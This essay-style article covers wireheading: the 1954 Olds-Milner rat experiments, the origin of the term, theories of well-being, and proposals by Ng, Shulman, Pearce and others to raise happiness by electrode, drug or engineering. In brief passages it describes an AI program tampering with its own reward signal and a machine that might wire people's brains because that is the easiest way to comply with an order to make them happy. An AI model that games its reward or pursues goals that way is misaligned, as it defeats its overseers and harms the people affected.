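# Wireheading: Pleasure by Electrode or Drug as a Route to Human Happiness

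## What wireheading means and where the idea began

Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward or pleasure system with an implanted electrode or a drug, rather than through the food, company or achievement that normally activates it. The idea grew out of experiments on rats in the 1950s, and the word comes from a 1969 science fiction story. Some writers have proposed wireheading as the most efficient way to make people happy, while others regard it as the clearest example of how the pursuit of happiness can go wrong. Artificial intelligence researchers also use the word for a program's interference with its own reward signal.

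### The experiment of 1954

In late 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with almost no surgical experience, tried to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain at McGill University in Montreal. Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, had taught him the technique. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), an X-ray showed the electrode well forward of its target, but the rat died before anyone could section its brain, so the exact site remains uncertain.

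Olds let this rat wander in a large box and gave it a brief pulse of current each time it entered one corner. He half expected it to avoid the corner, since a group at Yale had just found sites where stimulation drove animals away, according to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan report from the 1960s. But the rat came back. In a 1956 account quoted at length in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), Olds admits that he first put this down to curiosity. By the second day he could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. On a T-shaped platform it learned to turn right for the current and then, when he reversed the rule, to turn left. After a day without food, it ran down an arm of the T that had mash at the end, received a shock halfway along, and stopped there without going on to eat.

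To measure the effect, Olds and Milner used a Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever, in which an animal's rate of pressing shows how rewarding the lever's effect is. Milner built the box because the laboratory did not own one. Each press sent current into the rat's brain, which researchers call intracranial self-stimulation. Olds and Milner (1954) published the results that December in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat had three hours with a live lever and then thirty minutes with a dead one, and the experimenters recorded the share of half-minute intervals in which it pressed at least once. They classed a site as rewarding if the rat pressed more while the lever was live, and as punishing if it pressed less. Some sites made no difference.

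After a few minutes of learning, the first rat in the box pressed the lever about every five seconds, or some 700 times an hour. When Olds cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, but it started again after being given a single shock.

Olds recorded the rates that made the work famous later, after he had tried stimulating more areas of the brain. *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context*, a recent review, dates a figure of 2,000 presses an hour to 1954, but Thompson dates it to 1958. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the apparatus and reports the rates. A pair of silver wires, each a hundredth of an inch thick and bare only at the tip, carried between 5 and 100 microamperes for at most half a second per press. With no current, rats pressed the lever about 25 times in the first hour and five times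 or fewer in each hour after that. With current, they pressed about 200 times an hour for stimulation at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 for the rear of the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, thirst and sex), and up to 7,000 for one part of the midbrain.

The leading theory of the day, drive reduction, held that animals act only to relieve discomfort, so a reward is simply the end of discomfort. Rats that worked to add excitation to their own brains did not fit this theory. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a popular article from later in his career, Olds recalls how colleagues tried to explain the result without calling it reward. Perhaps the current merely agitated the rats, and they hit the lever because it was large and the box was small. Or perhaps each shock left something like an itch that only the next shock could relieve.

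Olds answered with a maze experiment in which rats ran for current alone. They took over 100 seconds on their first run of the first day and 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth. Agitation would not have taught them the route, and after a night without current they had no itch from recent stimulation to relieve. He also made rats cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next lever. They endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal. In 1958 Olds estimated that the drive was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger, and the later article reports that the animals tolerated four times as much footshock.

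Two further findings by Olds shaped the popular story of the insatiable rat. When he gave hungry rats only 45 minutes a day in a box with one pedal for food and another for current, they almost stopped eating, and he had to intervene to keep them from starving. When he made the current available around the clock, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed. This behavior depended on where the electrode was, and sites further forward did not produce it. A rat that pressed 1,000 times in a single daily hour for stimulation of the septal area, the region named in the title of the 1954 paper, still pressed only 1,000 times when it had the whole day.

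### How reward became pleasure

These tests did not measure what a rat feels. Olds and Milner had called the stimulation "rewarding in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself", which describes behaviour. B. F. Skinner, who invented the box, kept strictly to such descriptions. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, published in American Scientist, he treats food as reinforcing because a pigeon pecks faster after getting it, and declines to ask why. In a passage on Olds's rat, reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022), he puts "reinforced" in quotation marks, welcomes a step towards the physiology, and does not mention pleasure.

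Few others were so strict. Norgren recalls that reinforcement was then a synonym for reward, and reward meant pleasure, so people easily took a finding about levers as a finding about feelings. Olds himself called his 1956 article in *Scientific American* "Pleasure Centers in the Brain". He reused the title for the later piece, where he claims that his first rat had "an excited and happy look" and jokes that he knows because he has learned the rats' language. There was a little more evidence from 1936, when Erna and Frederic Gibbs tested over 400 sites in the brains of cats and found three where current made the animals purr. All three were in the part of the hypothalamus that Olds's rats worked hardest to stimulate twenty years later. But purring, like lever pressing, is behaviour and not direct evidence of feeling. *A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel's Principles*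 points out that the assumption was still around in 1985, when a standard neuroscience textbook described the neural basis of pleasure as poorly understood but still assumed that it overlapped or coincided with the brain systems for reward.

The word "centre" was as doubtful as "pleasure", because the rewarding sites were spread widely through the brain. In one early experiment Olds placed 76 electrodes throughout the middle and front of rats' brains. Rats sought the current at 36 sites, avoided it at 11, and did neither at the rest. According to the University of Michigan report, the rewarding region takes up nearly a third of the rat's brain. It includes a broad "field" where the effects are mild and a "focus" where the least current produces the most pressing. The focus is the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of nerve fibres that runs through the base of the forebrain, along the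 outer edges of the hypothalamus, and into the midbrain.

### How electrodes, drugs and ultrasound reach the system

The best-studied part of the reward system is a pathway that uses dopamine, one of the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Its cells sit in the ventral tegmental area, a small patch of the midbrain, and send fibres forward to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the front of the brain. A meal or a caress normally activates this pathway through the senses.

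An electrode stimulates the brain without going through the senses. Panagis, Vlachou and colleagues (2022) note in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Reward* that current in the medial forebrain bundle activates the dopamine pathway indirectly. On the usual account, the current fires other fibres in the tract, which excite cells in the ventral tegmental area, and those cells then release dopamine in the accumbens. Olds estimated that his electrodes fired cells at least half a millimetre from the tip. Because this reach is short, a small error in placement can make stimulation neutral or unpleasant instead of rewarding. Surgeons now use the same principle in deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to a chosen area. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* discusses the medial forebrain bundle as a target in people whose depression has resisted other treatment.

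Drugs travel in the blood and so act on the whole brain at once. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after cells release it. Heroin and morphine bind to opioid receptors, which, among other effects, frees dopamine cells from the cells that inhibit them. Drug reward and electrical reward overlap. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that both opiates facilitate self-stimulation of the hypothalamus by rats in a Skinner box.

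Focused ultrasound reaches a small target deep in the brain without surgery or drugs. A device outside the head sends sound waves through the skull to converge on the target. At low intensity, their pressure alters how readily nerve cells there fire. Researchers still dispute exactly how this happens, and the method is much newer than electrodes or drugs.

### The word and its uses

The name comes from a 1969 novella by the American science fiction writer Larry Niven, now titled "Death by Ecstasy". A wirehead in Niven's stories has a socket in the skull and a device, the droud, that feeds current to the pleasure centre. Most wireheads die of self-neglect. Niven explains the habit with laboratory rats that pressed a lever until they died, a worse outcome than Olds reported for his hungry animals. The stories also feature the tasp, which stimulates a person's pleasure centre from a distance,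 with or without consent. Long before Niven, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* described a chemical equivalent, soma.

Olds knew of such plots. A friend of his was writing a novel in which a boy and a girl carry pocket stimulators wired to their brains, and one shyly suggests that they exchange pushbuttons. Olds thought this a good joke but not a real threat, because probes leave scars in the brain that can cause epilepsy. He expected doctors to use the method only on patients who acutely needed treatment.

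The fear that a machine could control the mind is much older than the electrode. *Wireheads* (Jay, 2026) traces it over two centuries. Interviewed for Unseen Histories' *An Unnatural History of Technology in the Brain with Mike Jay* (2026), Jay starts with James Tilly Matthews, a tea merchant confined in London's Bethlem asylum in 1797. Matthews believed that a gang was controlling his thoughts with a machine called the Air Loom and a magnet hidden in his brain, and he is the first person on record to have held a belief of this kind. The telegraph later led doctors to picture the nervous system as wiring. In 1874 a doctor in Ohio pushed an electrified needle into the exposed brain of a servant, Mary Rafferty, and continued until she had a seizure; she fell into a coma and later died. In the 1950s the CIA, convinced that its rivals could reprogram minds, ran brutal experiments with drugs and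 electroshock. *On 'modified human agents'* places the discovery of the "pleasure centres" in a McGill laboratory whose head, Donald Hebb, also ran classified research on human isolation. The word "wirehead" still arouses suspicion, partly because of this history and partly because of the rat experiments.

Jay's title covers every attempt to join brains to machines, but the usual sense of wireheading is narrower and has a human and an artificial branch. The Alignment Forum is a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and its wiki entry *Wireheading* defines the human branch as artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure. The entry then extends the term to any method that maximises a good feeling while missing what we value, and on that reading cocaine, cigarettes and gambling all qualify. In the artificial branch, a computer program trained by a reward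 signal wireheads when it tampers with whatever produces the signal instead of doing the task. A program can do this without feeling anything, so the two branches may have only their structure in common.

### Reward, pleasure, happiness and well-being

Much of the argument about wireheading depends on four words that writers often swap for one another.

Reward, in the laboratory sense, is whatever makes an animal repeat the behaviour that produced it, whereas pleasure is a feeling. The two usually occur together, so researchers were slow to ask whether one could occur without the other, as "wanting" a thing can occur without "liking" it. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes a rat at the lever as the mirror image of a depressed patient, because the patient cannot summon the will to pursue what used to be rewarding, while the rat pursues the electrical current ahead of food and water. This comparison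 concerns motivation and leaves open how the current feels to the rat.

Happiness, as a lasting condition, is a person's general mood and satisfaction with life over months or years. A pleasant hour adds little to it, and a person can have many pleasant hours in an unhappy year. The Alignment Forum entry treats great pleasure as happiness when it describes a civilisation of people "blissing out" as one of maximum happiness.

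Well-being is what makes a life good for the person living it. There are three standard theories of what that is, and the disagreement between them is philosophical, so measuring dopamine cannot settle it.

- **Hedonism** holds that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If an electrode produced intense pleasure and went on producing it, then a hedonist would have to count the wearer's life as a very good one.
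- **Desire satisfaction** theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not it pleases them. Many versions count only the desires that a person would keep on informed reflection, which may exclude a craving that the electrode itself created.
- **Objective list** theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better even for someone who does not want or enjoy them. Pleasure usually has a place on the list, so stimulation could add something to a life and still leave it poor.

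### Where the positions part

If current at a rewarding site makes people crave more current without enjoying it, hedonism gives no reason to switch it on. According to the Alignment Forum entry, most forms of wireheading proposed so far may do only this, but there is no reason why a better form could not produce real pleasure. Before recommending the electrode, a hedonist would also need to know whether that pleasure would last and whether the user could stop. Someone who favors using technology to make people happier could instead reject the electrode and prefer to raise people's ordinary mood for life, so that they go on working, loving and noticing what happens to them.

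Critics of hedonism can accept all of those facts and still object. Their best-known evidence is that most people are reluctant to use an imaginary machine that would give them any experience they liked. Hedonists reply that people may be reluctant because they fear change or distrust machines, and that their reluctance is weak evidence about what is good for anyone.

Who controls the stimulation is a problem on any theory of well-being. A patient with a button, a doctor who sets the limits and a state with a tasp could deliver the same current for very different purposes. The controller could also be a machine told to make people happy, which might use electrodes because they are the easiest way to comply. If artificial agents tamper with their own reward when they can, another question is how closely their behaviour resembles that of a rat pressing a lever for brain stimulation.

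## The case for stimulating pleasure directly

Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist who has spent much of his career studying how to measure and compare people's welfare, wants researchers to build a machine that would let anyone stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brain. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*, he called brain stimulation his favourite of the ways science could make people happier.

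### Ng's argument

Put in order, his argument runs as follows.

1. Happiness is the only thing that is good in itself. By happiness Ng means all of a person's pleasant feelings, sensual and spiritual, minus all the unpleasant ones.
2. Ordinary goods lose their effect. Satiation dulls a pleasure while we are having it, and adaptation dulls it over months and years.
3. These limits evolved to stop us from overdoing things such as eating, and they act on pleasures that arrive through the senses. Electrical stimulation bypasses the senses. Our ancestors never encountered it, so natural selection had no occasion to build a limit into the pleasure centres themselves.
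4. The pleasure of stimulation therefore stays intense, however long or often a person uses it.
5. A mass-produced stimulator would probably cost no more than a television.
6. So stimulation could make people many times happier at low cost, while more familiar improvements add a few per cent.

Ng defended the first step by asking why we put up with unpleasant things. A student suffers through revision to pass an exam, and wants to pass because it will make someone's life happier. Wiblin objected that people have children even if doing so never makes them happy. Ng answered that evolution gave us some preferences because they spread our genes, and that acting on such a preference is irrational if it lowers happiness overall. He also said that everyone knows from experience that happiness is good. This is true, but other things could be good too, and most of his critics think some are.

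The second step is easier to accept. Ng observes that ordinary pleasures tend to be strong or lasting, but not both. Food and sex are intense but soon satiate us, while reading can occupy us for hours but gives only mild pleasure. A first television delights its owners, but they end up watching it for lack of anything better. Ng reports that even a Nobel Prize is said to elate its winner for only about two weeks.

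Ng considers the half a billion or more people in China who already live in reasonable comfort. He thinks another 100,000 yuan each would hardly make them happier in the long run. Collecting ten yuan from each would raise 5 billion yuan, which he believes would pay for the research needed to make a safe machine. He calculates that this is less than 0.025 per cent of China's foreign exchange reserves and less than 0.005 per cent of its annual output. He does not itemise the 5 billion, so although the sum is small by these comparisons, we cannot tell from it what the work would cost.

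Ng would pay millions of dollars for a machine of his own. When a correspondent in China asked whether he would volunteer for the human trials or wait until the country had experimented on prisoners, he said he would gladly be the first subject. He denied that this was altruism. He had read of a monkey that pressed a button for stimulation three times a second, sixteen hours a day, over many years, and wanted to be in its place. Doctors had put electrodes into patients' pleasure centres decades earlier, so Ng could be the first subject only for a machine meant for everyone.

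### What the argument depends on

A made-up example shows how much the argument depends on its fourth step. Suppose a new car gives its owner 4 units of happiness in the first year and, in each later year, half as much as the year before. The total never exceeds 8 units, however long the owner keeps the car. Now suppose a stimulator gives only 2 units a year, but does so every year without fading. Its total passes the car's during the fourth year and reaches 80 units after 40 years.

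The tenfold advantage comes entirely from the assumption that nobody adapts to the stimulator. If its effect also fades, the total drops quickly.

| Strength the stimulator loses each year | Total over 40 years, in units |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| 5 per cent | 35 |
| 10 per cent | 20 |
| 25 per cent | 8 |
| 50 per cent | 4 |

Ng's argument also does not require the pleasure to be perfectly constant. With these invented numbers, a stimulator that lost a tenth of its strength each year would still give more than twice as much pleasure as the car, and it would give less only if it lost more than a quarter a year.

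The example also assumes that the owner cannot buy another car. Someone who bought a new one every year, and enjoyed each as much as the first, would collect over 300 units in 40 years. Ng would say that people enjoy the later cars less. He points to studies which find that extra income and consumption add little to happiness above a certain level of comfort.

He expects no adaptation to stimulation, partly for evolutionary reasons and partly because animals kept pressing for years. The evolutionary argument is weak. Even if natural selection never produced a limit for electrical current, nerve cells may adjust to any strong, repeated input. Opioid drugs also bypass the senses, yet patients who take them for pain often find that they work less well over time.

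Steady pressing is also weak evidence. Two researchers point out in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* that it need not mean pleasure. When Wiblin raised this worry, Ng replied that he had not tried stimulation himself, but that judging from the reports he had read, people who receive it enjoy it very much. His case therefore depends on a few old reports from patients.

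### Is it unnatural, and would it end relationships?

Ng accepts that stimulation is unnatural because it played no part in our evolution, but says the same is true of most medical treatments and most of what civilisation has produced. The Prindle Institute (2019), which publishes essays on ethics, asks why an electrical jolt should count as less natural than chocolate or exercise, since people use all three to feel good. Ng replies to those who find the practice degrading that people often think this about foreign customs when they first encounter them, and that a liberal should tolerate a pleasure that harms nobody. He adds, for religious readers, that none of the Ten Commandments forbids it.

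These replies work against the claim that something is bad because it is unnatural, but they do not address a more practical worry that follows from Ng's third step. He expects the pleasure not to fade because evolution never prepared us for it. Feeling full stops us from eating until we are ill, but if evolution set no limit on this pleasure, we would have no similar protection against having too much of it. Ng would set a limit by law or by engineering. In the interview he suggested supplying the machines with electricity only between 7 and 10 p.m., which Wiblin took to mean that people would still go to work.

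The other objection is that people who can get pleasure from a switch will lose interest in one another. Ng replies that people would still have an innate need for company, and that stimulation is less fulfilling than a full sexual relationship or the highest spiritual experiences. He adds that relationships might improve, because happy people are easier to get on with. Even if people did see less of each other, he thinks the gain in happiness would outweigh the loss, as he believes it did when television reduced conversation.

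The first answer is not very reassuring, because hunger is an innate need too, and Olds's hungry rats almost stopped eating when they had to choose between food and current. In a case published in 1986, a patient who could stimulate herself at home spent whole days doing so and ignored her family. Happier people may well be better company, but only when they are not using the machine. Ng's limit of seven to ten in the evening would protect people's jobs better than their time with their families, because many people see their families during those hours.

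Ng uses the claim that stimulation is less fulfilling than sex, and a report that patients chose to stimulate themselves for at most half an hour a day, to show that people would not give up everything else for the machine. Elsewhere he says that stimulation could do more for human welfare than all previous inventions put together. Both could be true if the pleasure were moderate and never faded, as in the example above, but then he should not also promise overwhelming pleasure.

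His last answer will persuade only those who already agree that relationships are valuable because they make people happy. Someone who thinks a friendship is worth having for its own sake will not accept an equal amount of pleasure in exchange.

### Why the cause of a pleasure might not matter

A hedonist's deeper reply to the charge of unnaturalness is that where a pleasure comes from has no bearing on how good it is.

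The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *Precis of The Feeling of Value* that a cake is good only because of the experience it produces, while the experience is good in itself because it feels good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, phenomenal accounts of pleasure hold that a state is a pleasure because of how it feels. If both claims are right, two experiences that feel exactly alike are equally pleasant and equally good, even if one comes from an evening with friends and the other from an electrode in the brain.

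Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, arrived at much the same view in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), though joy from an electrode at first struck him as worth much less than joy from music or company. He suspects that we look down on the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to damage people's lives. If the joy he values corresponds to some activity in the brain, a well-placed current might produce a purer and stronger version of it. He imagines rich people saving up to spend their last years plugged in and then, as the price falls, a charity buying the same for the poor.

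Kaufman worried about people who would refuse to be wired up. If only happiness matters, a government would benefit them by forcing it on them. He found this repellent and wondered whether satisfying people's preferences might matter more than making them happy. But a small child may badly want to hold a burning coal, so satisfying preferences did not seem right either. He left the question open but leaned towards happiness.

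The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart had worked through the problem forty years earlier in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, held that push-pin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Smart points out that a follower of Bentham can still recommend poetry because it is more "fecund", meaning that it leads to further pleasures. Poetry sharpens the mind and stays interesting after push-pin has become boring.

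Smart then asks whether this defence would hold if people had electrodes like those of Olds's rats. He imagines a man who does his full share of work, comes home, and spends a few contented hours at the switch with no ill effects. The pleasure is so great and so easy to repeat that it does not need to lead to anything else. If machines did most of the work, nearly everyone could spend nearly all their time at the switch. Smart concludes that a pure hedonist would have to call such a society satisfactory.

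Smart did not like this conclusion. His first response was that men were made for higher things, although he knew that evolution had not made them for any purpose. He explained his reluctance by arguing that the word "happy" partly describes and partly expresses approval. We would be contented while using the switch, but the prospect does not content us now, so we hesitate to call the man happy. Smart thought that two utilitarians who disagreed about this case might differ only in attitude, with no further fact to settle the disagreement.

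He also considers the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of pleasure, in which enjoying yourself means doing what you want to be doing and not wanting to do anything else. By this test, a rat that ignores its food to press a lever is enjoying itself, whatever it feels. On a phenomenal account, which treats pleasure as a feeling, the same rat might be getting none. A hedonist who wants to know whether the electrode is worth having therefore needs to decide what pleasure is as well as what causes it.

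### Hedonium

If the cause of a pleasure does not matter, the kind of body that experiences it probably does not matter either. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible might then look for something better at producing it than a human with an electrode in their brain.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman gave the name "hedonium" to computing hardware arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" to its counterpart for pain. "Utilitronium" is sometimes a synonym for hedonium, but EA Forum's *Hedonium* notes that it can also cover whatever else a utilitarian might want to maximise, such as satisfied preferences.

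Shulman's reasoning is about quantities. The nervous systems of all the animals on Earth use a minute fraction of the Sun's energy, and efficient computers could run conscious programs for far less energy than brains need. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium or dolorium, the pleasures and pains of ordinary creatures would barely register in the total. The value of the future, for someone who counts only pleasure and pain, would then be roughly

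*H* × (expected hedonium) − *D* × (expected dolorium),

where *H* is the pleasure that each unit of hedonium yields and *D* is the pain that each unit of dolorium yields. Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal. Pain seems stronger than pleasure to us, he suggests, because a fatal injury costs an animal far more offspring than a single act of mating gains it, but a designer of hedonium could ignore this. A reader of the essay objected that pain is much easier to produce than pleasure, and Shulman replied that this too might be only a feature of evolved bodies. If he is right, then the future is good on balance as long as it contains more hedonium than dolorium.

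Shulman was working out what follows from a view, and few people say they want the result. *Hedonium is AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, endorses it and argues that we are put off because we confuse happiness with things that usually accompany it, such as variety. The post compares an ordinary comfortable life with an equally long one spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss. It claims that anyone who really imagines the bliss, without imagining boredom as well, will prefer the second life.

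The post also argues that variety has no value of its own. Its premise is that a full description of everyone's experiences leaves out nothing that matters. The writer concludes from this that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its separate moments. This does not follow, because a full description of a thousand experiences also shows whether they are all the same, so someone can accept the premise and still care about variety.

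David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, accepts part of the conclusion. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, writes that a classical utilitarian seems committed to converting all accessible matter into utilitronium, including people and animals. He admits that almost no one finds this appealing, partly because nobody expects to survive it as themselves. His compromise is to convert only lifeless matter far from any civilisation, because most people would be indifferent to hearing that a rock on the far side of the Moon had become blissful. He rejects constant stimulation for living minds because a mind that finds everything equally rewarding cannot tell good news from bad.

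The usual objection is that hedonium would contain pleasure without anyone living a happy life. *Why I hope certain hedonic utilitarians don't control the...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the most efficient source of pleasure might be a single moment on a loop, such as someone accepting a marriage proposal, or even a simulated butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold. A hedonist could reply that pleasure may require a mind with memories and plans. The post answers that anyone who hopes this is true already cares about something besides pleasure. This seems right, although it won't persuade a hedonist who would accept the butterfly.

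Nearly all theories of population ethics, not just hedonistic ones, face the problem of endless repetition. In *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill shows that it follows from two principles these theories share. One is that an outcome is better if someone in it is better off and nobody is worse off. The other is that it does not matter who has which level of welfare. Together they imply that a population of identical copies is better than a varied one of the same size, provided that each copy is better off than anyone in the varied population. MacAskill proposes that each near-duplicate of an existing life adds less value than the one before. A hedonist could adopt a similar view, but would have to give up the idea that a pleasure's value depends only on how it feels.

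### The narrower case for people in severe pain

Some advocates propose much less than Ng does. *On Wireheading* (2025), a blog post by Dave92F1 and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4, proposes trials in patients who are terminally ill, have severe pain that treatment has not relieved, and can still give informed consent. Surgeons would begin with people who already need brain tumour surgery, place electrodes in several reward regions, and record which patterns of current make the patients feel better. The trials would also test whether the effect fades and whether patients prefer it to their usual pain relief.

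In reply to the standard objections, the post argues that addiction hardly matters to someone with six months to live, and that the risk of surgery is small compared with the certainty of dying soon. It adds that doctors already alter brain chemistry when they prescribe opioids, which can cloud the mind and slow breathing.

This argument is stronger than Ng's because it assumes less. The effect has to last for months instead of decades, and the argument doesn't require pleasure to be the only good, since every plausible theory of well-being counts relief from agony as a benefit. The reply about surgery is inadequate, however, because a person with few good weeks left may have more to lose from a bleed or an infection that takes two of them.

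The post's use of evidence is also careless. It gives no source for its claim that about 40 per cent of terminal cancer patients have inadequate pain relief. It places Olds at Harvard instead of McGill and repeats the story that his rats chose the lever over food until they died.

The most serious difficulty, which readers of the post raised, is that a misplaced electrode might make patients desperate for more current without easing their pain. One reader suggested switching the current off and asking patients what it had been like. But a patient who craved the current might say whatever seemed likely to get it back. The researchers would have to promise beforehand that no answer would restore it, and the reader who thought of this worried that keeping the promise could itself be a form of torture.

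## The case for raising the level of happiness for life

The kind of stimulator Ng wants would please its owner only while it was running. David Pearce wants to raise people's ordinary mood enough that they feel well every day of their lives, even on days when nothing pleasant happens. In his 1999 essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, he complains that people who hear of such plans picture either a drugged citizen or a frantic rat.

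### Soma and the rat

The drugged citizen comes from *Brave New World*, where people take soma for short holidays from reality. Pearce describes it as a cross between a tranquilliser without a hangover and an opiate without addiction. It keeps its users content in a society that has given up love and intellectual progress. In *Happy-people-pills for all*, the philosopher Mark Walker (2011) notes that a little soma lifts the mood, a larger dose sedates, and a very large one causes hallucinations. Huxley later admitted that no real drug does all three. A treatment that only lifted mood would lack the sedation that makes soma useful to the novel's rulers. Those rulers have also abolished marriage and discouraged lasting friendship, so we cannot tell from the story what soma would do to people who still had both.

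Pearce suspects that we would feel more pleased for the rat if we did not regard rats as vermin. His more serious complaint is that the rat and the soma user have both stopped caring about the rest of life, which he thinks great happiness need not cause. Drugs that raise dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding. MDMA makes people affectionate, and he hopes for safer drugs that would do the same.

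Cocaine raises dopamine too, however, and Pearce reports in the same essay that rats and monkeys with unlimited access to it do almost nothing but take it, and die within a month. The difference may be that an animal with a lever repeats the one action that brings its reward, whereas a constantly high mood would not reward any particular action.

Pearce regards electrodes and drugs as "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" until people can inherit a capacity for lifelong well-being. He holds this view even though he believes that the electrode's pleasure never fades, a claim that needs separate evidence.

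### A higher set point

Pearce explains ordinary unhappiness through evolution. Restless, anxious animals left more offspring than contented ones, so we inherited brains that pull our mood back to a usual level, the set point. In *The End of Suffering*, published in Philosophy Now, he says that no improvement in people's surroundings can permanently change this level, and that even a Garden of Eden would contain suffering.

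Psychologists have modelled the pull towards the set point mathematically. In simplified form, the change in a person's mood from one day to the next is

*k* × (set point − present mood) + the effect of that day's events,

where *k* is the speed of return. Suppose a woman's set point is 5 and *k* is one half. Good news lifts her mood to 9, and if nothing else happens it falls to 7 the next day, then to 6, then to 5.5. The treadmill of hedonic adaptation is this process of return, while the set point is the level to which she returns, a distinction that reductholism draws in *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*. A pay rise or an evening with a stimulator changes her mood for a while. Pearce wants to change the set point itself. If hers rose to 13, the feedback that now wears away her good moods would lift her back to 13 after a bad day.

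She would still have better and worse days, which Pearce thinks is essential. EA Forum's *David Pearce* quotes his phrase for the goal, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", and contrasts it with constant maximum bliss.

| Option | How it feels now | Under constant stimulation | With 8 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Visiting a friend | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Walking on a sprained ankle | −3 | 10 | 5 |

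Under constant stimulation all three options feel equally good, so the woman's feelings give her no reason to rest the ankle. Adding 8 to each option instead preserves the ranking, and visiting the friend still feels 8 units better than walking on the ankle. She can choose as she does now without ever feeling bad. On his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce compares such a life to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. He adds that the worst moments of our descendants could be better than our best. In the example, adding 9 would achieve this, since walking on the ankle would then feel like 6 and the best option now feels like 5.

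The sum works only if people can feel better than 10. If they can't, reading and visiting the friend would both feel like 10, and she could no longer choose between them by how they feel. Pearce therefore needs to raise the maximum as well as the average, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Keeping happiness from getting stuck

Adding the same amount of happiness to everything also leaves open what would make a person stop one enjoyable activity and begin another. Satiation now makes us do this. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson (2016) tries to design a replacement for satiation. He uses "wirehead" more broadly than usual, for anyone who has changed their reward system so as to be happy all the time, which would include the people Pearce hopes for.

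Gómez-Emilsson distinguishes three kinds of euphoria, based on a study of how drugs affect people. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or the expectation of something great. Slow euphoria comes from opioids or a hug. Spiritual euphoria comes from meditation, psychedelics or a new view of life as a whole. Fast and slow euphoria both trigger feedback in the brain that reduces the effect of each successive dose of a drug. When the user stops, the feedback produces the opposite feeling, so people feel low after stimulants and anxious after sedatives. He thinks electrodes avoid both problems, but he relies on Pearce for this claim.

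Even a euphoria that never faded could ruin someone's life. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, and people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. Fast euphoria also narrows a person's sense of who they are. In Gómez-Emilsson's example, a woman saves for retirement because she identifies with herself in 2059, while someone on methamphetamine can think only of "me, right now".

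His solution is a cycle in which feeling one kind of euphoria would make that kind temporarily harder to feel and another kind easier. His genetically engineered characters, Link and Leona, work energetically in the morning, become creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and relax completely at night. They are never unhappy, but they always have a reason to move on. Unlike the rat's reward, which strengthens the habit that produced it, theirs strengthens the habit of changing activity.

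Gómez-Emilsson also worries about competition. Minds that did not care how they felt could put all their effort into surviving and multiplying, and might crowd out minds that devoted some effort to joy. He concludes that happy people will have to stay useful to others, perhaps by discovering new pleasant states of mind and selling the knowledge. Both this and the cycle are speculative, and he expects the cycle to cost billions of dollars in research. But his account explains why a high average mood would not be enough, since a person could have one and still be stuck.

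### Pills modelled on cheerful people

Walker uses "happiness" to mean frequent good moods. He makes the more modest proposal of using drugs to give ordinary people the moods of the hyperthymic, who are naturally happier than most. He describes a widow who consulted the psychiatrist Richard Friedman after losing her husband to cancer and losing her job within a year. She was sad but not depressed, and had come for advice about her son, who was coping badly. She told Friedman that she had been "happy for no good reason" all her life.

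Walker's short-term plan is to test existing antidepressants on people who are not depressed. A review by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues found 135 studies of antidepressants in healthy volunteers, but only 17 lasted more than two weeks, and only one lasted the six weeks usual in trials for depression. The reviewers saw signs that the drugs lifted mood and that the effect grew over time. Most of the studies looked for side effects rather than happiness, and they found side effects including nausea, tremor and poor sleep. Some volunteers felt so ill that they dropped out.

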